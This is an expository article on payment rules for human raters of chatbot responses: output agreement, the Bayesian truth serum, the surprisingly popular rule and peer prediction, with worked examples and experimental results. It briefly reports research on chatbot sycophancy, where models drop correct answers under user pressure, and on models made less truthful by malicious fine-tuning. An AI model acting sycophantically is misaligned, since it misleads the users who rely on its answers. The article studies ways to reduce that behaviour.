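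The bonus matters because the wording of such questions can be ambiguous. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) includes a similar rating task about choices in economic games. Its instructions define socially appropriate behavior as what "most people agree" is correct or ethical, which calls for a prediction. But participants are also supposed to answer truthfully, based on their own opinions of what is appropriate. A participant who disagrees with the majority could reasonably give either her own view or the majority's, and a bonus for matching the most common answer would encourage her to give the majority's.

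Paying people to match each other's ratings measures the norms they perceive, which may differ from what they privately think. If Katz had paid fraternity members this way to rate admitting minorities, most would probably have called it inappropriate. Their ratings would have correctly measured the perceived norm but been misleading about their private opinions.

A developer could use the same rule, a bonus for matching the most common answer, to learn which chatbot responses people think others would find offensive. The bonus should depend on matching members of the reference group, the people whose views the developer is asking about. Raters paid to match each other will predict other raters' answers instead of, for example, those of the country's adults. The developer also won't learn how divided raters expect people to be, because a rater who expects a 51% majority gives the same answer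 as one who expects 99%.

To get percentages, the developer can pay a sample of the reference group a flat fee for their own answers, then pay raters more the closer their estimates come to the sample's actual split. The sample's fee must be flat because if the sample also earned a bonus for agreement, the raters would be predicting other people's predictions.

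## The Bayesian truth serum

Output agreement pays for common answers, so a rater who thinks she is in the minority earns more by hiding her view. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in *Science* in 2004, pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer that 30% of raters give can therefore earn more than one that 70% give, if raters predicted that fewer than 30% would give it.

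### How the score works

For each question, BTS takes four steps:

1. Each rater gives her own answer.
2. Each rater predicts what percentage of the raters will give each answer.
3. The developer calculates each answer's actual share and the geometric mean of the predictions for it.
4. Each rater receives an information score for her answer and a prediction score for her forecast.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the full formula. In slightly simpler notation, a rater who gives answer k scores:

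Score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α · Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

- x_k is the share of raters who gave answer k.
- ȳ_k is the geometric mean of all the raters' predictions for answer k.
- y_j is this rater's own prediction for answer j.
- Σ_j means adding up the terms for every possible answer j.
- α is a positive number that sets how much the prediction score counts.

The first term is the information score, which is positive when an answer is more common than predicted. The second is the prediction score (before weighting by α), which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

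The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. For predictions of 10% and 40% it is 20%, while the ordinary average is 25%. A single prediction of 0% would make the geometric mean zero and the information score infinite, so surveys usually require a prediction of at least 1% for every answer.

Suppose 30% of raters choose response A and 70% choose response B, but everyone predicted 20% and 80%.

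| Response | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | ln(0.30 / 0.20) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 |
| B | 70% | 80% | ln(0.70 / 0.80) = ln(0.875) ≈ −0.13 |

The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people predicted, not because it is rare. If everyone had predicted 40% for A, A would have scored about −0.29 and B about 0.15.

Everyone in the example made the same forecast, so they all get the same prediction score, 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about −0.03. A rater who had predicted 60% for A would have scored about −0.18. With α = 1, the raters' scores always add up to zero, so a developer has to pay a base fee and use the scores only to decide who gets more.

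### Why honest answers should pay

The incentive to answer honestly depends on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think, as Dawes argued they should, because the formula does not measure honesty itself. Suppose everyone reasons as if they had already seen eight people choose between A and B, and two of them had chosen A. A rater who prefers A adds herself to the sample and estimates that three in nine people prefer A, or 33%. A rater who prefers B estimates that two in nine prefer A, or 22%.

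The rater who prefers A knows she is probably in the minority. But she expects people who prefer B to predict only 22% for A, which brings the geometric mean of the predictions down to about 25%. She therefore expects A to be more common than predicted (33% against 25%) and B to be less common (67% against 74%). Allowing for her uncertainty about the true shares, she can expect an information score of about 0.15 if she answers A and −0.13 if she answers B. With the same beliefs, she would earn more under output agreement by answering B.

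A rater who prefers B also does best by being honest, since her expected score is about 0.02 for B and −0.30 for A. Both raters therefore expect their own answer to score higher, even though they disagree. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, compare this to the SAT, the US college admission test. Two students who give different answers to a question can't both be right, but each does best by giving the answer she believes.

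The same reasoning applies to embarrassing facts. Weaver and Prelec give the example of a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so will give higher estimates of how common it is than people who have not. They will therefore expect the average prediction to be too low and "yes" to be surprisingly common.

### What the proof assumes

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning it is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest too. The proof relies on assumptions that real raters satisfy only roughly.

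One assumption is a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how widespread each view might be and then updates on their own view by Bayes's rule. If this were literally true, everyone who preferred A would make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that in practice, like-minded people's predictions vary considerably. They also doubt that people have any estimate of public opinion that their own view hasn't already influenced.

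The incentive also disappears if people don't use their own view as evidence. In the first section's example, sixty of the hundred raters prefer A, but all one hundred predict 70% for B. If they answer honestly, A scores ln(0.6/0.3), about 0.69, and B scores ln(0.4/0.7), about −0.56. BTS therefore rewards the majority's honest answers, which output agreement would penalize. But if the raters also know that everyone makes the same prediction, they expect a score of about zero for either answer, so BTS gives them no financial reason to lie or to be honest.

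The proof also assumes so many respondents that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. Preference datasets often have only a few raters per comparison. Suppose there are five, all of them predict 75% for A, and three of the first four choose A. If the fifth also chooses A, its share becomes 80% and she scores about 0.06. If she chooses B, her own vote raises B's share from 25% to 40% and she scores about 0.47. Raters in a small panel therefore have a reason to choose whichever answer they expect to be rare. Mytsyk and colleagues mention a 2012 version that works for small groups but only for questions with two possible answers, which is enough for comparing two responses.

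Finally, the proof assumes that people care only about their score. A rater may also want to please an employer or teach a chatbot good values, and the payment has to outweigh those goals. In a study by Treiman and colleagues, participants gave up money, though only tiny sums, when they thought their choices would train an AI.

Even if all these assumptions hold, honesty is not the only equilibrium. Suppose 1,000 raters all choose the longer response without reading either, and all predict that 99% will choose it. Everyone scores zero, which is also the average score when everyone is honest. A rater who chose the shorter response instead would get an information score of ln(0.001/0.01), or about −2.3. Unlike under output agreement, coordinating can't raise raters' average pay, but it can save them the work of reading the responses.

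### Tests in which researchers could detect lies

Researchers can't easily test whether BTS makes people more honest about their opinions, because they don't know what those opinions are. Weaver and Prelec avoided this problem by asking people which brands, films, historical figures and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognize one of those was lying, careless or mistaken.

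In the first experiment, with 133 people, the top-scoring third of the BTS group won $25 each. In the control group, a random third won $25, and the researchers asked everyone to answer honestly. In the second experiment, with 117 people, the BTS group earned $1.50 per point of information score and saw after each item what each answer paid. In both experiments, some people also earned money for every item they claimed to recognize (10 cents in the first and 25 cents in the second), which gave them a reason to lie.

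| Experiment | Group | Invented items "recognized", no reward for claiming | With a reward for claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Control | 20% | 42% |
| First | BTS | 14% | 14% |
| Second | Control | 24% | 55% |
| Second | BTS | 13% | 16% |

BTS nearly eliminated the effect of the reward for lying. It hardly reduced claims to recognize real items, so people weren't just saying no to everything. But it didn't correct honest mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of the BTS group said they recognized "interjunction", an invented term that resembles "interjection", and 43% claimed to know a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film.

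The first experiment also showed that truthful answers score higher only if enough people give them. In the BTS group that was not paid for claiming recognition, claiming to recognize an invented item scored −0.99 on average, and not claiming to recognize it scored 0.34. Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for the people who had been paid to claim recognition and had never heard of BTS. So many of them lied that claiming to recognize an invented item scored 0.23 and not claiming to scored 0.08, which means BTS payments would have rewarded more lying in that group.

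BTS also did better than an honesty oath. In a later experiment, 70 people earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. Those who had signed the oath claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, while those paid by BTS claimed to recognize 21%. The experiment had no group without either treatment, so it doesn't show whether the oath helped.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested BTS on coin flips, because honest reports should average about 50% heads. Almost 4,000 Mechanical Turk workers flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. The control group reported 57% heads. The BTS group, who were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus, reported 53%. BTS removed a little over half of the excess heads. In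 a similar experiment, about 3,000 people reported dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers. BTS again made the reports more honest, but not fully honest.

These tasks differ from rating chatbots because a person who reports a false coin flip knows she is lying, while a rater who picks the response most people would like may think she is doing her job. A bonus for honesty might therefore not change the rater's answer.

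### Tests on admissions and opinions

In a 2012 survey, Prelec and two colleagues applied BTS to a more sensitive subject. They asked 2,155 academic psychologists at major US universities whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people individually. Instead, they told one group that they would donate more to charity the more truthful its answers were, as measured by BTS. They promised the other group a donation that didn't depend on the answers.

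In the BTS group, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% in the control group. The figures were 35.0% and 27.0% for presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, and 1.7% and 0.6% for falsifying data, though this last difference could be due to chance. Across the ten practices, BTS tended to raise admissions more for those that psychologists considered harder to defend, although most of those who admitted stopping data collection early thought it defensible. The overall pattern would fit BTS reducing concealment, because people have less reason to hide minor faults. But the survey had no record of what the psychologists had done, so the researchers had to assume that few people would confess to something they hadn't done.

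Weaver and Prelec tested BTS on a preference by asking people to vote on whether to donate $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the majority's decision was binding, 44% voted to donate. When the vote was hypothetical, 76% did, but adding a bonus determined by BTS brought this down to 47%. This suggests that BTS can reduce the tendency to give an admirable answer when it costs nothing. However, the experiment had only 114 people in four groups, so it can't rule out that BTS left a bias of 10 or 20 points.

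The least encouraging result comes from the test most like an ordinary opinion survey. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate a 2021 study by Schoenegger that had found differences between answers given under BTS and ordinary answers. The replication was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. The researchers asked 706 people in the UK to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as modesty, torture and free will.

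The BTS group's answers didn't differ significantly from the control group's for any statement, though one had a p-value of 0.007006, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.007. The average difference, measured by Cramér's V (0 when two groups answer identically), was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the earlier study. With groups of about 170 people, chance alone would produce an average difference of at least 0.087.

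Schoenegger and Verheyen leave open that BTS may sometimes work, because their study could have missed small effects and other questions might give different results. People also had little reason to lie about most of these statements, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. This suggests that BTS is more useful to a developer when raters have a strong reason to misreport their views, such as fear of losing work, than when they feel free to say which of two chatbot responses is better.

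### Is it the scoring or the promise?

A BTS survey usually combines four changes. It offers more money, tells people that honest answers earn more, asks for predictions, and actually pays according to the scores. Any of these could change people's answers.

Higher pay alone doesn't seem to explain the effect of BTS. When Frank and colleagues raised the control group's pay to match what people could expect to earn under BTS, honesty didn't improve. Schoenegger and Verheyen also found no significant difference between their ordinary control group and a group whose members could win a £1 bonus for the "quality" of their answers.

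The promise that honest answers will be rewarded is probably responsible for much of the effect. The coin-flippers who reported fewer heads had never seen a score. In Frank and colleagues' dice experiment, one group was only told about the algorithm, while another saw each answer's current score beside the answer. The second group's reports were closest to honest, but the difference between the two groups was not significant for individual rolls.

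Weaver and Prelec's donation vote supports the same explanation. Far fewer people voted to donate in the BTS group than in the ordinary hypothetical vote, even though voting to donate turned out to score 0.35 and voting against scored −0.10. They must have been responding to something other than the actual scores, most likely the statement that truthful answers would earn more.

But BTS scores can also reduce false claims when people haven't been told that honesty pays. Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the same recognition survey without mentioning honesty, explaining the payments or asking for predictions. After each item, people saw how much each answer paid, based on scores from the earlier BTS group. At first they claimed to recognize many of the invented items, but they claimed fewer as the survey went on. By the last quarter, they claimed fewer than the earlier control group, and about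 as few as people who had been told that honesty pays.

This kind of learning may not carry over to opinions. In the recognition survey, people could learn the general lesson that claiming to know unfamiliar things loses money. With opinions, seeing the scores may only teach people which answer pays. A rater who sees that response A scores 0.69 and response B scores −0.56 has a reason to choose A whatever she thinks of it. Frank and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked people to choose their own payment, from 10 cents to $1, for a 20-question quiz. Showing the scores next to the options made 80 cents a more popular choice, but nobody can tell whether the people who chose it were being more honest or just choosing an option with a high score. A developer who uses BTS to collect preferences should keep the scores hidden until raters have finished.

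Predicting other people's answers might also change people's own, by prompting them to think about other views. Schoenegger and Verheyen had one group predict the distribution of answers alongside each statement, without any BTS bonus. The control group made its predictions only after answering all seven statements. The groups differed significantly on one statement, but the test treated the control group's answers as exact population figures. When the researchers used tests that allowed for sampling error in both groups, they found no significant differences between any of the four groups. The evidence that predicting changes people's own answers is therefore very weak, at least for statements like these.

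The wording of the promise can also lead people to confuse their own answers with their predictions of others' answers. Frank and colleagues told people that the score showed "how truthful and informative you are being about the average person". A rater could reasonably take this to mean that she should report what the average person thinks. Weaver and Prelec's wording is safer for collecting people's own answers. Their participants were told that only they knew whether they recognized an item, and that people who tell the truth score higher overall.

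### What BTS would require in a preference dataset

None of these tests used comparisons of chatbot responses. A developer who wants to try BTS on such comparisons would first have to settle which question raters are answering, because BTS rewards honest answers to the question as raters understand it. If they all take "Which response is better?" to mean "Which one fits the guidelines?", BTS will reward honest answers about the guidelines, so a developer who wants raters' own views would still have to ask for them.

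The predictions also have to be about the people whose answers determine the scores. If the developer asks what percentage of adults in the country would prefer A but calculates the actual percentage from a panel of raters, an answer can seem surprisingly common just because the panel is unrepresentative.

BTS adds work because every rater has to predict the other raters' answers for each comparison. Weaver and Prelec suggest asking only a small random group for predictions and using those predictions to score everyone else. It is less clear how many raters each comparison needs. In their second experiment, the scores favored honest answers in samples of 10 to 36 people, but nearly everyone agreed about many of the invented items, so contested comparisons would probably need more raters.

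Developers risk biasing their results if they use the scores to remove raters. In Weaver and Prelec's recognition survey, people with lower total scores tended to say they recognized more invented items (the correlation was −0.60), and the researchers suggest that dropping the three lowest scorers might have improved the data. But when the questions ask about preferences, an honest rater can score badly on item after item because she holds views that are less common than people predict. In the worked example, everyone who preferred B scored below zero. Removing such raters would skew the results toward views that are more common than people predict.

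### The surprisingly popular answer

Developers can also use people's answers and predictions to choose between the answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer. With two options, this is the one whose actual share is higher than its average predicted share.

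Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. People who know the right answer also know that many others don't, so they expect to be outvoted, while people who say yes expect almost everyone to agree. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share of the answers, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

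Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes in a world where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% in a world where it is. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their average prediction falls between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, "yes" is less popular than predicted, so the right answer is "no". A majority vote would give "yes" in both worlds.

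The researchers tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and prices of modern artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people had predicted that others' answers would split almost evenly, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority.

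The rule can also help experts, as the art prices show. Art professionals knew that few pieces sell for more than $30,000, so they were reluctant to price any particular piece that high. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of judging it correctly, but a majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes were enough to classify a piece as expensive, which removed the bias toward low prices.

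A developer could use the rule in the same way when a few raters may know something the others don't, such as whether a response gives the wrong medication dose or contains a subtle bug. Coyne's evidence role for raters covers such questions. The rule can still fail if the available evidence is misleading or if nobody on the panel has the relevant knowledge.

There is no reason to expect the rule to pick the right answer when raters disagree about values, because the theory behind it assumes that one answer is correct and that people have different evidence about which one it is. If 30% of raters prefer a joke about religion and everyone predicted 20%, the joke is surprisingly popular, but 70% of raters still prefer the alternative. The rule would choose the joke because raters underestimated its popularity, even though the minority hasn't discovered a fact that the majority missed.

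Many comparisons involve both facts and values. A minority of raters might prefer response A because they noticed an error in B or because they like A's politics, and A would be just as surprisingly popular in either case. Asking about accuracy separately partly solves this. The developer can then apply the surprisingly popular rule to the factual question and count raters' own answers to the preference question. The developer can do this even when paying raters by BTS, because the scores determine who gets more money and needn't affect how the developer combines the labels.

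Raters who care about the outcome could manipulate the surprisingly popular rule. A rater who wants A to win can predict a very low share for it, which makes its actual share look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest BTS payments as protection, since the prediction score penalizes a dishonest forecast.

### Tests with language models

In 2026, Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* applied BTS to language models instead of people, with four models judging 871 code review items. Every version of BTS, and the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. But the BTS versions better estimated how likely each verdict was to be right, reducing the average calibration error by 21 to 32%.

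This test provides little evidence about human raters. The four models had learned from much of the same data, so they were likely to make the same mistakes, whereas BTS needs people whose views provide separate evidence. The models also weren't trying to earn a high score, so the test couldn't show whether BTS payments encourage honesty. Finally, the panel had only four members, and the proof behind BTS assumes a very large group.

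Mytsyk and colleagues did train a model to raise its score, using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of responses from the model, each with an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer, and scored them against each other. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training needed no correct answers or human preferences. But reinforcement learning adjusts a model directly toward higher scores over many rounds, while a human rater has to believe that honest answers earn a higher score, often without ever seeing hers.

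## Peer prediction that asks only for the rater's own answer

A developer who pays raters by the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) has to ask at least some of them to predict how others will answer. Other peer prediction rules ask raters only for their own answers and score those against other raters' answers. These rules are hard to design without reverting to output agreement, which pays raters for choosing what they expect others to choose. Researchers have largely solved this problem in theory for questions with a right answer, but not for contested values.

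### Turning an answer into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) named peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with sites such as eBay in mind, where buyers rate sellers. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one, so a bonus for agreeing with other buyers would lead her to hide what happened.

Miller and colleagues treat each report as a forecast of another rater's report and pay for its accuracy. Their 2004 draft gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of its users and a bad one satisfies 45%. By Bayes's rule, a user should put the chance that the next user will be satisfied at 54% after a bad experience and 71% after a good one.

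Under output agreement, the dissatisfied user would claim to be satisfied, because 54% is more than half. Under the forecasting rule, software converts a "bad" report into a 54% forecast and a "good" report into a 71% forecast. The rater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to the next user's actual report. The dissatisfied user expects −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. (Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the incentive.)

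The software needs all these probabilities. A site with years of ratings could estimate them, but a developer with a new pair of chatbot responses has no rating history to use. A language model might estimate them instead. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a language model predict someone else's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through malicious fine-tuning. But the participants were also language models, so this is not evidence about how people respond to the payments.

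Raters can also raise their scores under the 2005 rule by colluding. If everyone in the example always reports "good", each scores ln(0.71), or −0.34, whereas honest raters average about −0.63.

### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use a rater's answers on several tasks to make this kind of collusion worthless. In the simplest version, a rater earns $1 if her answer matches a peer's answer on the same task, and loses $1 if it matches the peer's answer on a different task:

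Payment = 1[match on the same task] − 1[match on a different task]

Each bracketed term equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The second term removes the agreement that would occur even if nobody looked at the tasks.

Suppose 10% of chatbot responses contain a factual error, and careful raters judge 80% of responses correctly, whether or not there is an error. They will flag 26% of all responses, many of them wrongly. A rater who thinks she has found an error should expect another careful rater to flag the same response only 38% of the time. Output agreement would therefore pay her more, on average, for approving the response. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, she expects to earn 38 − 26 = 12 cents by flagging it and to lose 12 cents by approving it.

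A rater who approves everything without reading matches careful peers 74% of the time, whether the two answers are for the same task or different ones, so she earns nothing on average. If all the raters approve everything, a match on different tasks cancels each match on the same task, so nobody earns anything.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. They assumed that each task has a hidden right answer and that a rater who makes an effort has at least a 50% chance of finding it. They contrasted such tasks with ones that have no right answer, where an honest rater may be in the minority.

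Even when the assumptions hold, the reward for effort can be small. Careful raters in the example earn about 6 cents per response on average. If checking a response takes two minutes and a rater values her time at $12 an hour, the developer would have to raise the stakes from $1 to more than $6 per match to make checking worthwhile.

The rule also loses its main advantage when raters choose between two responses, because "left" and "right" don't mean the same thing on every task the way "contains an error" does. If the software randomizes the positions, each side wins about half the time, so the expected deduction is 50 cents whatever the rater clicks. The rule then gives the same incentives as output agreement. It stops paying people for always clicking left, but it still pays them for clicking the response they expect most people to like.

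### A rule for comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a rule specifically for comparisons. It uses three raters and three responses:

- Rater i compares a with a′.
- Rater j compares a third response, a″, with a′.
- Rater k compares a″ with a.

Each rater's answer, s, is +1 if she prefers the response named first and −1 if she prefers the other. Rater i earns

s_i s_j − s_i s_k

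so she gains by giving the same answer as j and loses by giving the same answer as k. The reasoning is that if she prefers a to a′, this is some evidence that a is strong and a′ is weak. A third response should then be more likely to beat a′ than to beat a.

Call the three responses A, B and C, and suppose i compares A with B. The table shows what she earns.

| j's choice | k's choice | i earns if she picks A | i earns if she picks B |
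|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | 2 | −2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | 2 |

In the top row, the other two raters ranked A above C and C above B. If rater i picks B over A, she creates a cycle in which each response beats one and loses to another, and she loses 2 points. In the middle rows, either pick is consistent with the other two answers, so she earns nothing. The rule in effect tests whether her answer and the other two fit a single ordering of the responses.

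Suppose the three responses have a true order of quality and all six orders are equally likely. Raters pick the better response 70% of the time when the two are next to each other in the order, and 85% when one is the best and the other the worst. If rater i prefers A to B, she should expect a 56.7% chance that another rater prefers C to B and a 43.3% chance that another rater prefers C to A. Her expected payment is 2 × (0.567 − 0.433), or about 0.27, if she is honest, and −0.27 if she lies.

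The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most raters would prefer a to a′, and most would prefer a′ to a″, then the share who would prefer a to a″ is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model, which reward models usually rely on, has this property. Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that raters are interchangeable, and that before anyone reads the responses, each response is equally likely to be the better one.

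Under these assumptions, they prove that a rater earns less by lying if the others are honest. Honesty also pays better than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except the one in which all the raters reverse their answers, which pays the same. If all the raters answer at random or always give the same answer, they earn zero on average.

The developer needs at least three responses per prompt and raters for the extra pairs. Chen, Feng and Yu show how to add the missing pairs to any set of comparisons without making it more than six times larger.

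### Tests on sushi and music

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on existing data by calculating what people would have earned. In one dataset, 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The main test used 249 of them, women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan, chosen to fit the model's assumptions better. With their real rankings, 76.3% of the women would have earned a positive average payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. For all 5,000 people, the figure with real rankings was 78.5%.

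The assumptions held only partly. Among the 249 women, majority preferences were transitive for every set of three sushi types, but strongly transitive for only 69% of those sets.

Nearly a quarter of the women would have earned nothing or lost money by reporting their real preferences. Some probably had unusual tastes and would have done better by reversing all their answers. Others may have been unlucky, because each person's payment was an average of 100 random draws. Such an average is typically off by more than 0.1, and the mean payment was only 0.137.

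For the second test, Chen, Feng and Yu adapted the rule to social networks. A person gains by giving the same answer as a friend and loses by giving the same answer as someone who isn't a friend. They applied this to 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, treating each user's listening record as an honest answer to whether they listened to an artist. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% listened to, honest users would have earned 0.37 on average, and 76% of them would have earned a positive amount. Random answers would have earned close to zero. The rule worked less well for the Beatles, where the average was 0.137.

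Both tests compared real preferences only with random answers. Neither included raters who give the answer they expect from the majority, which is the alternative that matters most for preference data. The people in the datasets also weren't paid under the rule, so the tests can't show whether it would have changed their answers.

### Paying for agreement between rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler rule for raters who rank several responses. It compares a rater's ranking with each peer's, one pair of responses at a time. She gains a point for every pair they put in the same order and loses one for every pair they put in opposite orders. With four responses there are six pairs, so two identical rankings score 6 and two opposite rankings score −6. If the rankings differ only in the order of two neighboring responses,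 the score is 4.

This is output agreement applied to pairs, with nothing subtracted from the payment. Chen and colleagues argue that rewarding agreement is safer for comparisons than for labels. If nearly every paper submitted to a conference is acceptable, a reviewer paid for agreement will call a weak paper acceptable too. But if she has to say which of two papers is better, neither answer is an obvious default.

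The proof assumes that all raters see noisy versions of the same underlying order, and that each rater is more likely to see any two responses in the right order than in the wrong one. A peer is therefore more likely than not to agree with her about each pair. It allows raters to differ in accuracy but not in what they value.

Under this assumption, honesty maximizes a rater's average score and also gives her at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any particular score. This matters to a rater who needs a minimum score to be rehired and cares little about the average. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) had introduced this stricter standard in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* and observed that no existing peer prediction rule naturally met it without strong assumptions.

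Chen and colleagues simulated 25 raters ranking 30 items, using two standard models that satisfy their assumption. Honest rankings earned more than random, partly shuffled, fixed or reversed ones. On the sushi data, people's real rankings usually earned more than these alternatives, though not at every point in the distribution of payments. Average payments also fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking more, so the rule detected careless work. These tests also didn't include raters who submitted the ranking they expected from their peers.

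### Agreeing without reading

Evidence from human players is less encouraging for peer prediction than the simulations. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment with a peer prediction rule in which people played a repeated game in real time. Players learned to coordinate on answers that contained no information. When payment did not depend on peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful. Honesty took no more effort than lying in this game, so the peer prediction payments caused dishonesty that was mostly absent without them.

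The experiment tested an older kind of rule. Later ones, such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, make constant answers unprofitable, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that raters can still coordinate on any signal that they all see and that takes little effort to observe. With chatbot responses, the obvious candidate is length.

Under the three-rater rule for comparisons, raters can earn more by all picking the longer response than by answering honestly. Their answers then always fit a single order. When A is longer than B, rater i earns 2 if C's length falls between the lengths of A and B and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. Honest raters in the worked example earned 0.27. The ranking rule has the same weakness, since raters who all rank by length get the maximum score. The proofs don't cover this case because they assume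 that raters respond only to their own opinions of quality.

Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater, so that raters can't coordinate on position or exact wording. Raters could still coordinate on length unless the rephrasing changes it, and rephrasing could also change which response people prefer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would work less well when raters share a signal that takes little effort to observe.

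Another defense, from Dasgupta and Ghosh, is that careful and honest work is essentially the only equilibrium under their rule if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted rater also judges each task. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that a developer with trusted raters may not need peer prediction. Checking some answers against a trusted rater's and paying a flat amount for the rest gives stronger guarantees with fewer checks than many peer prediction rules. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks too wasteful at the scale required. The choice between checks and peer prediction depends on what a check costs when the question is factual, but checks don't help with preferences, because no trusted rater knows what someone else prefers.

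In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan modeled preference raters who decide how much effort to make as well as whether to be honest. They wanted a payment rule under which honesty is an equilibrium, uninformed answers are not, and effort is worthwhile. They proposed a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement but had not yet proved that it has these properties.

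### When a rater knows she is in the minority

Both rules for comparisons treat a preference as a noisy reading of a ranking that all the raters share. A rater who prefers A therefore has reason to think that a peer probably does too, so her own answer matches her best prediction of the peer's. The proofs thus exclude raters who prefer one response but expect a peer to prefer the other.

Suppose a rater prefers A but knows that 70% of her peers prefer B. The table shows her expected payment under each rule if her peers answer honestly. For Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the positions of the responses are random. For the three-rater rule, raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and C's score is halfway between A's and B's. For BTS, all the raters know the 70–30 split and predict it correctly.

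| Rule | Honest answer (A) | Majority answer (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three-rater rule, 2024 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ranking agreement, 2026, for one pair and one peer | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| BTS information score | 0 | 0 |

When a rater knows the consensus, the 2024 rule therefore does no better than simple agreement. Strong transitivity makes the rule reward honesty in a rater who doesn't know the consensus, but here it makes the rule penalize honesty. Choosing a different third response, C, doesn't help, because under strong transitivity C is always more likely to beat A, the less popular response, than to beat B. If nearly everyone prefers C to both, the honest rater loses only about 0.05, but the rule then gives hardly any incentive in either direction.

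If strong transitivity fails, the rule can reward honest answers from the minority, but only by penalizing honest answers from the majority. In the first section's example of a question about eating meat, suppose the third response is D, which declines to discuss morality. Suppose also that 70% of raters are meat-eaters who rank B first, A second and D last, while 30% are vegetarians who rank A first, D second and B last. Then 30% of raters prefer D to B, and none prefer D to A. A vegetarian who honestly picks A over B expects to earn 0.60, but a meat-eater who honestly picks B expects to lose 0.60.

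This problem affects every payment rule that uses only the raters' answers. If two raters have the same beliefs about their peers but opposite opinions, each answer has the same expected payment for both, so at most one can expect to earn more by being honest. The best the rule can do is give both answers the same expected payment, as BTS does here and a flat fee always does.

BTS does better when raters have only a rough idea of the split. In the previous section's example, a rater who estimates that only 33% of people share her preference for A still expects to gain by reporting it under BTS. With the same beliefs, she would expect to lose 17 cents by picking A under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which compares her answer with answers on unrelated tasks, where each side wins half the time.

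As with output agreement, false consensus weakens the pressure to misreport. The pressure is therefore strongest on raters who know that their values are unusual, such as vegetarians or members of a small religion.

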